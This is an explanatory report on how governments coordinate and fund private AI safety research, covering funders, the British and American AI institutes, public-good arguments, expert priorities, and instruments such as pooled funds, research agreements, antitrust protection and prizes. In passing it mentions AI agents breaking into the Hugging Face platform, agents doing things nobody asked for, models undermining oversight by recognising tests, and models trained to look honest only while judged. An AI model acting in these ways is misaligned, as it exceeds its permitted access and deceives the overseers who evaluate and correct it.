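# Government coordination of private AI safety research, and the political support it needs

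## Who pays for AI safety research, and why would a government coordinate it?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended and stay under human oversight; evaluation, which measures what a system can do and how it behaves; and safeguards, which stop people from using a system to do harm. One project might test whether a language model gives a novice useful help with a chemical weapon. Another might build a monitor for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human supervision, and count how often the monitor detects an agent doing something nobody asked for. Companies and charitable foundations fund much of this work. Since 2023 governments have funded some of it too, and a few have begun to influence research they do not fund.

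Private AI safety research is safety research that companies or philanthropies pay for, wherever the researchers work. For example, the Californian non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36m grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

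Coordination means influencing which research happens, who does it and how widely they share the results, without owning the organisations that do it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, coordinates research this way when it picks projects for the Alignment Project, a fund that mixes public and company money. OpenAI gave the fund $7.5m in February 2026 and said the gift would not change how the institute selects projects, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports. OpenAI still runs its own laboratory, and the grantees still work for their own employers.

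A constituency is a set of organised groups that benefit from a programme and will spend effort or money to defend it. The trade association techUK, which represents British technology firms, asked the government for more AI Security Institute funding before the Budget of autumn 2026. Its *Budget Bytes* described the resulting increase as a win for techUK's members. Asking for an increase takes little effort, though, and nobody yet knows whether techUK would spend much effort or money to stop a cut.

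### The payers

AI companies are probably the largest payers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ safety teams, which work with the companies' own models and computers. There is no reliable public figure for the teams' cost or headcount, and one would be hard to interpret. Much of the expense is computing time that a company in effect sells to itself. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully also improves the product, so the researcher's salary could count as either safety or product spending. The companies' gifts to outsiders are easier to see, but they are small. OpenAI's $7.5m gift is one of the larger ones on record.

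Philanthropy is only slightly better documented. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly directs the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's giving at more than $600m in fiscal 2025, but that total covers every cause they support, and global health has taken the largest share of their giving so far. The share that went to AI is unknown, though a single grant of $36m to Redwood suggests that it is not trivial.

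According to Stan's article, a further $40bn a year depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. This figure cannot describe Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, because it is more than sixty times what they gave in fiscal 2025 and nearly twice the roughly $21bn that Forbes India counts in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation together. At most, it is a hope about what other people, newly rich from the listings, might donate, so it is safer to leave it out of any overview of the field.

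Even the order of magnitude of safety research funding is uncertain for two other philanthropies. Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, among the backers of the Alignment Project but gives no amount for it. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, holds a large stake in the company, so its wealth changes with the company's valuation. It is unclear how much of that wealth goes to safety research in a given year.

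Nearly all the other private money also depends on AI company valuations. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, the grantmaker Chen (2026) names employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation as sources exposed to a crash in those valuations, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds safety work, are heavily exposed too. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500m in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest, but the move did not reduce their exposure to a crash. One commenter on Chen's post guessed that the chance of an 80 per cent fall within two years was 10 per cent or somewhat higher. Another replied that safety funding might matter much less if AI had stalled, which is a fair point, though existing models would keep running after a fall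 in share prices.

Among the payers whose figures are known, public bodies spend the least and are the most open about it. The British institute reports £66m a year and the American one receives $10m. Both sums cover testing models as well as research, so they overstate research spending and are not directly comparable with a philanthropist's grants. Gifts in kind make comparison harder still. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced up to £200m in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models at a new biosecurity laboratory. The companies set the price of a credit, and serving the model may cost them much less.

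### The two government institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, building on a taskforce set up earlier that year. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security". In the official statement, carried in *UK AI Security Institute established* by the aerospace and defence trade body ADS, the government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. On an undated page of its website, the institute claims £66m in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15m in grants for outside researchers, and priority access to publicly owned computing worth more than £1.5bn. DSIT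 says in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The Treasury's October 2026 package contained an additional £120m for AISI, but this can't be added to the yearly £66m without knowing how many years it covers.

The American body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the department kept it within NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that he gave it a stronger commercial emphasis but kept its work on system safety and vulnerabilities. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation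 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to serve as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research. It tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel companies to take part.

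CAISSI is also much the smaller of the two. It received $10m in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and Congress is still arguing about whether to raise the sum. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding figures differ because Transformer includes a government loan of $10m spread over two years and ABC News does not. AISI's £66m is roughly $88m, which is nearly nine times $10m and nearly six times $15m. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it has some stake in the subject, but its arithmetic holds.) As of November 2026 CAISSI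 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials are to move to the White House.

### The case for coordination

Most arguments for state involvement start from the economic idea of a public good, which is something that people can use without using it up and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Clean air is the usual example. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would be another, since any developer could apply it without leaving less for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may provide too little AI safety because the company that takes a safety measure bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Each company and each country is therefore tempted to let others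 pay, which economists call free riding.

In an invented example, three AI firms could all use the results of a research project that costs 10 and is worth 6 to each firm. A firm that paid for it alone would lose 4, so no firm does. If the three split the cost evenly, each would pay 3.33 and come out 2.67 ahead, for a combined gain of 8.

The three firms are unlikely to split the cost evenly, because two are enough to cover it. If two of them pay 5 each, both still gain 1, and the third gains the full 6 without paying. Every firm would prefer to be the third, and while each waits for the other two to commit, the research does not happen. A government can solve this in several ways. It can pay the 10 itself. It can offer 5 to whichever firm puts up the other 5, which gives that firm a reason to go ahead. Or it can spend almost nothing and hold a pledge of 3.33 from each firm that takes effect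 only when all three have signed, so no firm can benefit by leaving the others to pay.

The last of these weakens the case for a large public programme, because the firms could draw up such a contract without a government. The companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. With only three participants, bargaining may well succeed, and the case for public money then depends on there being some obstacle to a deal, such as distrust, fear of competition law, disagreement about what the results are worth, or too many firms to negotiate together.

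A small change in the numbers can change the answer. If the results are worth 12 to one firm, that firm will pay the project's cost of 10 itself, and a public grant would produce no extra research. The grant's additionality, meaning the research that happens only because of it, would be zero. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if it has a member willing to pay the full cost alone, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may play this role for AI safety globally.

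Suppose instead that the results are worth only 3 to each firm but 20 to the public, because they make a catastrophe less likely. The firms' combined benefit is 9, which is less than the cost of 10, so no contract between them will get them to pay. Only someone acting for the public has a reason to. This case is probably closer than the first to the real worry about AI, because a company cannot lose more than it has in a disaster, and the harm to other people could be far greater.

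Firms that keep their research secret are likely to duplicate each other's work. Suppose a project costs 10, its results are worth 12 to each of the three firms, and each firm keeps what it learns to itself. All three then run the project, spending 30 in total to learn what one of them could have found out for 10. A smaller developer that cannot afford the 10 learns nothing. Secret research also isn't a public good until somebody publishes it, because although the knowledge doesn't wear out, its owner can exclude others from it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same pattern in plans for AI emergencies. Organisations that plan alone may repeat each other's work, write incompatible procedures and leave gaps that none of them has noticed. The paper is about incident response, so applying its point to research is an analogy, though a close one.

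Companies may have little objection to sharing safety research on some subjects. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a scientific meeting in Singapore, gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards because a crash frightens passengers away from both. It calls AI research of this kind "areas of mutual interest" and lists as examples some verification methods, risk management standards, and the thresholds at which a risk calls for action. If the comparison holds, a government may only need to provide the venue.

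Other topics attract no company because they are slow, expensive or unlikely to improve a product. When OpenAI announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it argued that outside teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one organisation's plans, and that some research should still matter if today's dominant methods do not scale. It also said that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do work that needs large computers and advanced models. Together, these statements imply a division of labour in which somebody other than the companies has to identify the missing research.

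### What experts would fund first

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to find the gaps in what they call AI reliability and security research, a field that largely coincides with AI safety research, by asking researchers to rate 105 topics. They invited 515 people, mostly people who had written important papers on the listed topics, and 53 completed at least one assessment between December 2024 and March 2025. (The published response rate is 10.6 per cent, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3.) Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated topics within them on two scales from 1 to 5. Importance measured how strongly they agreed that solving the topic's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn in economic damage. Tractability measured how strongly they agreed that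 spending about $10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team then multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

| Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
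| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Respondents rated practical measurement above theory. Six of the ten most promising topics concern better tests for dangerous abilities. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one topic both important and tractable.

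The ranking deserves very little weight. The perfect importance score in the first row comes from only three people. If one of them had ticked "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the topic's promise score would have dropped to about 18.4, and the topic would have fallen from first place to fifth or lower. The whole sample is thin. The 53 respondents rated about five topics each, which gives fewer than 280 ratings, or under three per topic. The survey's reported total of 546 assessments seems to count the two scales separately. The invitations went mainly to people who had published on these topics, and respondents then picked their own specialities, so many were in effect rating their own field. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, which is about right. Only the monitoring of agents had a reasonable number of raters, and events in 2026 have given little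 reason to doubt that choice of topic.

The more useful result for a government may be the eight topics that respondents rated as highly important but out of reach for $10m in two years. Some concern the security of the systems that hold AI models, such as controlling access, protecting supply chains and managing the keys that guard a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The others concern understanding more deeply what goes on inside models, including how to get a model to reveal what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues think these topics probably need larger programmes over several years, and they recommend coordinated security initiatives of more than $10m. They also want governments to signal which topics lack attention. A company with a product to launch soon has little reason to start a programme that takes years and whose results its rivals will share.

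The Singapore meeting, held on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sought agreement instead of scores. A planning committee of eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan, drafted the text, and participants commented on it over several rounds. The participants were an unusual mix. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the state AI institutes of Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore, all taking part in their individual capacities.

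They sorted technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how severe and how likely harms are. Development covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control means monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when necessary. Policy research was outside the scope, and the *Singapore Consensus* calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. The participants agreed on a list with room for everyone's subject, which is easier than agreeing on a budget. The document does not estimate what any topic would cost or say which to drop if money runs short, and these omissions matter to a funder as much as the areas of agreement do.

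Many of the same people met in Singapore again in May 2026, and contributors from 13 countries revised the priorities. They made societal resilience a fourth area, which covers preparing institutions and infrastructure for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. In 2025 it had been a sub-heading under control. They also singled out three problems that had grown since 2025. The first was misuse, especially in cyber attacks and sexual abuse imagery. The second was the safety of models whose weights anyone can download; they estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The third was models that undermine oversight, for instance by recognising when they are being tested. They also added ten principles for managing the risk of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs.

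The 2026 group also agreed that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents, and that new methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. This complicates the case for funding research, because more money for research does not help when developers don't use the results. In terms of the invented example, the project would be finished and paid for, but the firms would not use what it produced.

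### The case against

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, made the classic objection to steering science in "The Republic of Science" in 1962. He asked readers to imagine a group assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If each person takes a share of the pieces and works alone, they achieve almost nothing, since few pieces in any one share fit together. If one person directs all the others, the group goes no faster than the director can think. The best arrangement is to let them all work in sight of one another, so that each time someone fits a piece, everyone else sees what has become possible next. Polanyi held that scientists coordinate themselves in this way by publishing, watching what others publish, and adjusting. He argued that no central authority could do as well, because nobody at the centre knows what thousands of specialists know.

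Polanyi accepted that the state should pay for science, provided that scientific opinion decided which people and subjects deserved support. He objected to outsiders setting goals for research, because he thought they could hold science back but could not usefully direct it. He made an exception for emergencies in which scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest, and a supporter of coordination could argue that advanced AI is such an emergency. But officials can declare an emergency whenever they want control, and may be slow to declare it over.

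A related objection is that a coordinator may fund too few approaches to alignment when nobody knows which will work. Suppose there are three independent approaches, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If a coordinator puts all the money into the favourite and that raises its chance to 45 per cent, there is less duplication, but success is also less likely. Some duplication is also useful because a result that two teams reach separately deserves more trust than a result from one.

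However, this calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent. If three companies build similar models in similar ways and all back the same approach, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 66 per cent back towards 30, at three times the price of a single attempt. The expert survey does not show whether private funders now back different approaches or the same one. A coordinator could add variety by funding whatever the companies ignore, though governments are sometimes reluctant to do this because failed projects look bad in an audit.

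It is unclear whether officials know enough to choose which research to support. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit people into government, and harder still to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reports that he was arguing for more resources for CAISSI, which makes the admission more credible. But Britain's AI Security Institute says its staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a government can hire such people if it pays for them and gives them interesting work. Hiring experts would not remove the difficulty, though, because the survey shows that specialists have only a handful of opinions to offer on most topics, and officials who consult them will take on their uncertainty as well as their enthusiasms.

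The most troubling objection for people worried about AI is that some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement. Pursuing some safety measures may advance capabilities, and other measures may require advanced capabilities. The survey's top-ranked topic, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, is a plausible case. A developer that could make such predictions would know when to be careful, but also what to build next. A programme that paid for this work and shared the results widely could speed up AI development and give the results to states or groups that should not have them. This objection conflicts with the argument about secrecy. Sharing a test that reveals a dangerous flaw is nearly always good, but sharing a training technique that makes a model both more obedient and more capable may not be. Whoever decides whether to share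 a technique has to understand it well enough to judge.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters of coordination have to show additionality. The public-good argument establishes only that some useful research could go unfunded, not that a particular programme funds it. Supporters would need to identify projects that, without the programme, no company or foundation would have funded or that would have come years later, and then someone who used the results. Counting grants does not show this, and neither does counting the companies that joined, because a firm may welcome a government's name on work it was going to do anyway.

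Polanyi's puzzle-solvers need no director because they can all see every piece. His argument is strong where research results are open, and an official who overrides researchers' judgement there will probably do harm. But much of the relevant work in AI happens inside a few companies, on models that outsiders cannot examine, and people working on one part of a problem may not know that a competitor solved it last year. The mechanism Polanyi described is missing when results stay secret. Opponents of government coordination who rely on his argument would need evidence that companies publish enough, and soon enough, for others to adjust their work.

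This suggests an order of preference that both sides might accept. A government can make more information available to researchers, without judging which approach is best, by arranging for companies to share findings or by giving outside researchers access to the companies' models. Funding neglected topics requires more judgement, and telling companies what to research requires the most. The public-good argument is strongest for sharing findings and giving access. It gives little support to telling companies what to research, except where the work would benefit the public greatly and the companies little, and someone in government is competent to recognise such cases.

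## What can a government do, from asking to compelling?

Governments have at least nine ways to influence safety research they do not own. The table lists them roughly from gentlest to most forceful.

| Instrument | Who chooses the research | What participants give up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing priorities and convening | Researchers and funders | Time |
| Pooled funds and matching | The fund's selection panel | Money, and the final say over who gets it |
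| Computing time and data | Researchers propose, and whoever allocates the machines decides | Capacity they could have used themselves |
| Joint research agreements and consortia | The partners together | Some rights over the results |
| Protection from antitrust law | The companies | Secrecy about the project's existence |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Officials set the goal, entrants choose the method | The cost of failed attempts |
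| Conditions on public contracts | The purchasing agency | Freedom over whatever the clause covers |
| Required safety spending | The companies, within an official definition of safety | Money |
| Orders under emergency powers | The government | Control of machines, staff or products |

### Asking

Publishing a list of priorities costs almost nothing, and a funder with no strong views may follow it. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed that the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, write AI security and reliability into the national research plan. The two bodies would also survey progress every year and name the most urgent problems. A yearly survey, unlike a single round of expert opinion, could show which problems no longer need money.

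*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security by importance. It ranks sharing information about incidents second and public-private partnerships sixth. Three of the team work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and the paper discloses that several recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. The research institute RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of that influence. Even so, a government that adopts a list like this one should expect it to reflect suppliers' interests.

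Convening means bringing organisations together to share information or agree on a plan. In July 2026, for example, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI systems discover (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Organisations can decline such an invitation, but the pressure to accept depends on what else the government could do.

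China shows how strong that pressure might be. Its government works partly through associations that stand between ministries and companies. Several ministries backed the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry helps run it. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data, disclose more and support research on the risks of advanced systems. In February 2025 Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations, so its members keep their own laboratories and research plans.

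The companies' pledges carry no penalties, and outsiders have few published figures to check them against. But since August 2023 the same companies have had to register public-facing generative models with China's internet regulator. A company that ignored a state-backed association would still need officials' approval for its next product, so these pledges probably have more force than their wording alone gives them. There is little public evidence on whether the pledges have produced new research.

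### Paying

In a pooled fund, governments, companies and foundations pay into one grant programme and a panel picks the projects, as in Britain's Alignment Project. With matching, the government adds public money in proportion to private money, for instance a pound for every pound a company gives. Ministers like matching because each public pound seems to fund twice as much research, but it does so only if the company would not have spent its own pound on such research anyway.

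Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts £10 into a research fund and a firm matches it, for an advertised total of £20. If the firm finds £6 of its share by cutting its existing grants to universities, its total giving rises by only £4. The fund then adds £14 of new research, or £1.40 for each public pound instead of the advertised £2. If the firm cut its other grants by the full £10, the fund would add only £10 of new research, all paid for by the public, and the firm would have its name on the fund without giving any more than before.

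The government's own money needs the same check. If the science ministry took 3 of its 10 from existing AI safety grants, the new research would fall from 14 to 11.

One remedy is to match only the increase in a firm's giving. Suppose the firm gave away 15 the year before and now gives 19, with 10 going to the fund and 9 elsewhere. The government adds 4, so there is 8 of new research for 4 of public money. That restores the ratio of two to one, although the programme is much smaller. This remedy assumes that the firm will still join on less generous terms and that auditors can see all its giving. Auditors can track cash grants, but they would struggle with in-house research or credits for using a model.

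Some displacement may be worth accepting. If the 6 had paid for poor projects and the fund's panel chooses better ones, the research improves even though the total is lower than advertised. A government should still count the 14, or it will overestimate how well matching works.

Computing time can matter more than cash to a university group that cannot afford to run large models. In January 2024 the NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which federal agencies and companies give researchers access to computers, data and models. A company gives up almost nothing by lending idle machines, but a great deal by lending machines its own teams are waiting to use. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) predicts that companies will often have to choose between lending machines and using them themselves, because the best ones are scarce.

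Governments also have data that nobody can buy. Zelikow and his co-authors point to classified intelligence, law enforcement records and readings from government computer systems, which researchers may need to build defences. Someone writing a test of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons would write a better one if they knew where past weapons programmes got stuck. The government would then have good reason to keep the test secret, so the project would do little for researchers outside it.

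### Research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract that lets an American federal laboratory do research with a company. Congress created it in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot give the company money. The company can contribute the same resources as well as money. The partners agree on a work plan before they start, so either can refuse a topic.

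Usually, the company owns what its employees invent and the government owns what federal employees invent. If a federal employee had any part in an invention, the laboratory must ensure the company has the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field. The government retains a permanent, free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. In exceptional cases, such as a health or safety need that the company is not meeting, the government can make the company license the invention to someone else.

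The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that the company brings to the project. It may withhold the project's results from the public for up to five years, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, if those results would have been trade secrets had the company produced them alone.

AI changes so quickly that a method for catching deception in this year's models could be useless after five years of secrecy. The rule permits secrecy but doesn't require it, so a government that wants other developers to use the results can negotiate for early publication before it signs. The rules on inventions matter less here, because another safety team usually needs the test questions, the data and access to the model more than a patent licence.

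NIST used a consortium version of the CRADA for its AI safety consortium, which opened in 2024 with more than 200 members. Kraprayoon proposes a better-funded consortium led by the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Companies would supply model access and computing credits. In return, they would see the results early, share rights in them, and have government-funded researchers work on their "deployment challenges". The companies would keep full commercial rights, and the government could use the results for any government purpose. The agencies would sign the contracts under other transaction authority, which exempts them from many purchasing rules and, unlike a CRADA, lets them pay companies.

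SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, is a well-known precedent for research funded jointly by companies and government. The terms Kraprayoon suggests should attract companies, but they also weaken the case for public money, because companies have good reason to solve their own deployment problems without help. To produce research that would not otherwise happen, the consortium would have to spend much of its budget on problems its members do not find urgent, which would leave it with less to offer them.

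### Protection from antitrust law

Companies that work together without a government partner may violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal *per se*, meaning that the courts will not hear a justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Private plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their losses.

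Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. A 1993 amendment extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, whether or not the partners notify the government. Partners can also limit their liability for damages by telling the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing a written agreement, who they are and what they plan to do. Once the government publishes a short notice, a plaintiff who proves harm from the notified activity can recover only actual damages plus interest and costs, instead of triple damages. Notification does not make the project legal, and officials do not approve it.

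The protection covers research, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that it does not cover exchanging information on prices, costs or sales that the project does not need, restricting how a partner markets or supplies its products, or dividing up a market. Partners who do these things are subject to the ordinary law, under which price fixing and market division are illegal *per se*. Felstead, a lawyer, thinks companies could probably use the Act to design tests together or to exchange ways of measuring a model's robustness, but an agreement to pause development would probably fall outside it. He also notes that the rule-of-reason clause applies to people "making or performing a contract", so companies that only discuss their findings informally may not qualify.

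Some companies and researchers claim that fear of antitrust law deters laboratories from working together on safety. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Felstead concludes that laboratories avoid deep engagement with their competitors because they fear legal, financial and reputational harm. But he does not identify any project abandoned for this reason, and he says that most forms of safety collaboration would probably survive a legal challenge.

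The companies' behaviour is evidence against the claim, at least for research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

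Antitrust officials from both parties agree with him. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet with any leading laboratory that has a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these statements, adds that private plaintiffs might still sue. That risk is the best remaining argument for the claim, since officials' assurances do not bind them.

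A company could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge a proposed project. In 2025, Felstead knew of no leading laboratory that had done so, and suggested that companies might fear an ambiguous answer. Perhaps they do, but a company that had a joint research project ready and thought the law was in its way would surely have requested a review. Commercial secrecy, which is less flattering for companies to admit, explains the lack of deeper cooperation at least as well.

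Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to companies agreeing to slow down, but much less of one to joint safety research. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a slowdown agreement as a limit on output and refuse to hear the safety argument at all. The law firm contrasts such agreements with joint investment in safety research where each company sets its own timetable. By October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

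In Felstead's analysis of one pausing scheme, a company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk, while companies that sign a contract to pause together face a great deal. The risk is uncertain if a shared auditor tells them all when to stop, but if a law orders them to stop, obeying it does not violate antitrust law. A government can therefore make a pause lawful more easily by compelling companies to stop than by encouraging them to agree.

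Governments can also make several smaller fixes. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and in 2015 Congress added a formal antitrust exemption for it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from AI companies. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* reported that the proposal had gone into a defence bill, but described progress before the end of 2026 as unlikely.

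The agencies could also issue new general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the previous ones, which dated from 2000, in December 2024 (Mondaq, *FTC And DOJ Withdraw Guidelines For Collaborations Among Competitors*) and were still working on replacements in July 2026. The old guidelines had a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts this test would help the leading AI companies, of which there are only a few.

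Competitors outside a safety agreement have reason to be wary of it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against withdrawing the guidelines, so he is hardly hostile to cooperation in general. But he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter AI Central, explains that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. This danger is small when companies share a way to detect deception but large when they decide together which models are fit for sale, so an exemption for research could safely be much broader than one for release decisions.

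### Prizes and contracts

A prize pays for a result and leaves the method to the entrants. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, rewarded teams whose AI systems found and repaired software flaws. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if someone makes it to a set standard. In 2009 donors used one to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Kraprayoon suggests purchase commitments for AI security problems with clear milestones, such as building a secure computing environment for training large models.

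Entrants bear the cost of failure, so the prize must be large. If three teams each spend 10 and have an equal chance of winning, the prize has to be at least 30 for an entrant to break even on average. The government gets three attempts for its 30, which may be good value when nobody knows which method will work.

A prize needs a test that entrants cannot game. Secure hardware suits a prize because the judges can hire people to try to break in. Much alignment research lacks such a test, since a team could train a model to behave honestly during the judging without making it honest elsewhere.

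A government can also put conditions on what it buys. In spring 2026 the General Services Administration, which purchases for federal agencies, had a draft clause on data ownership, licensing and the use of "American AI systems" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An agency could similarly require a supplier to share safety findings or give independent researchers access to its model. The supplier can refuse by giving up the contract, so the condition works only if the supplier values the contract more than what it would have to share.

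A government can offer companies more than contracts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies could reveal more about the AI systems they use internally in exchange for access to energy and help with security. Zelikow and colleagues recommend long contracts that depend less on yearly budgets, since a company will not build expensive facilities for a customer whose funding may end the next year.

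### Compelling

The simplest way to get companies to pay for safety research is to require it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This was a recommendation, but a legislature could make it a legal requirement.

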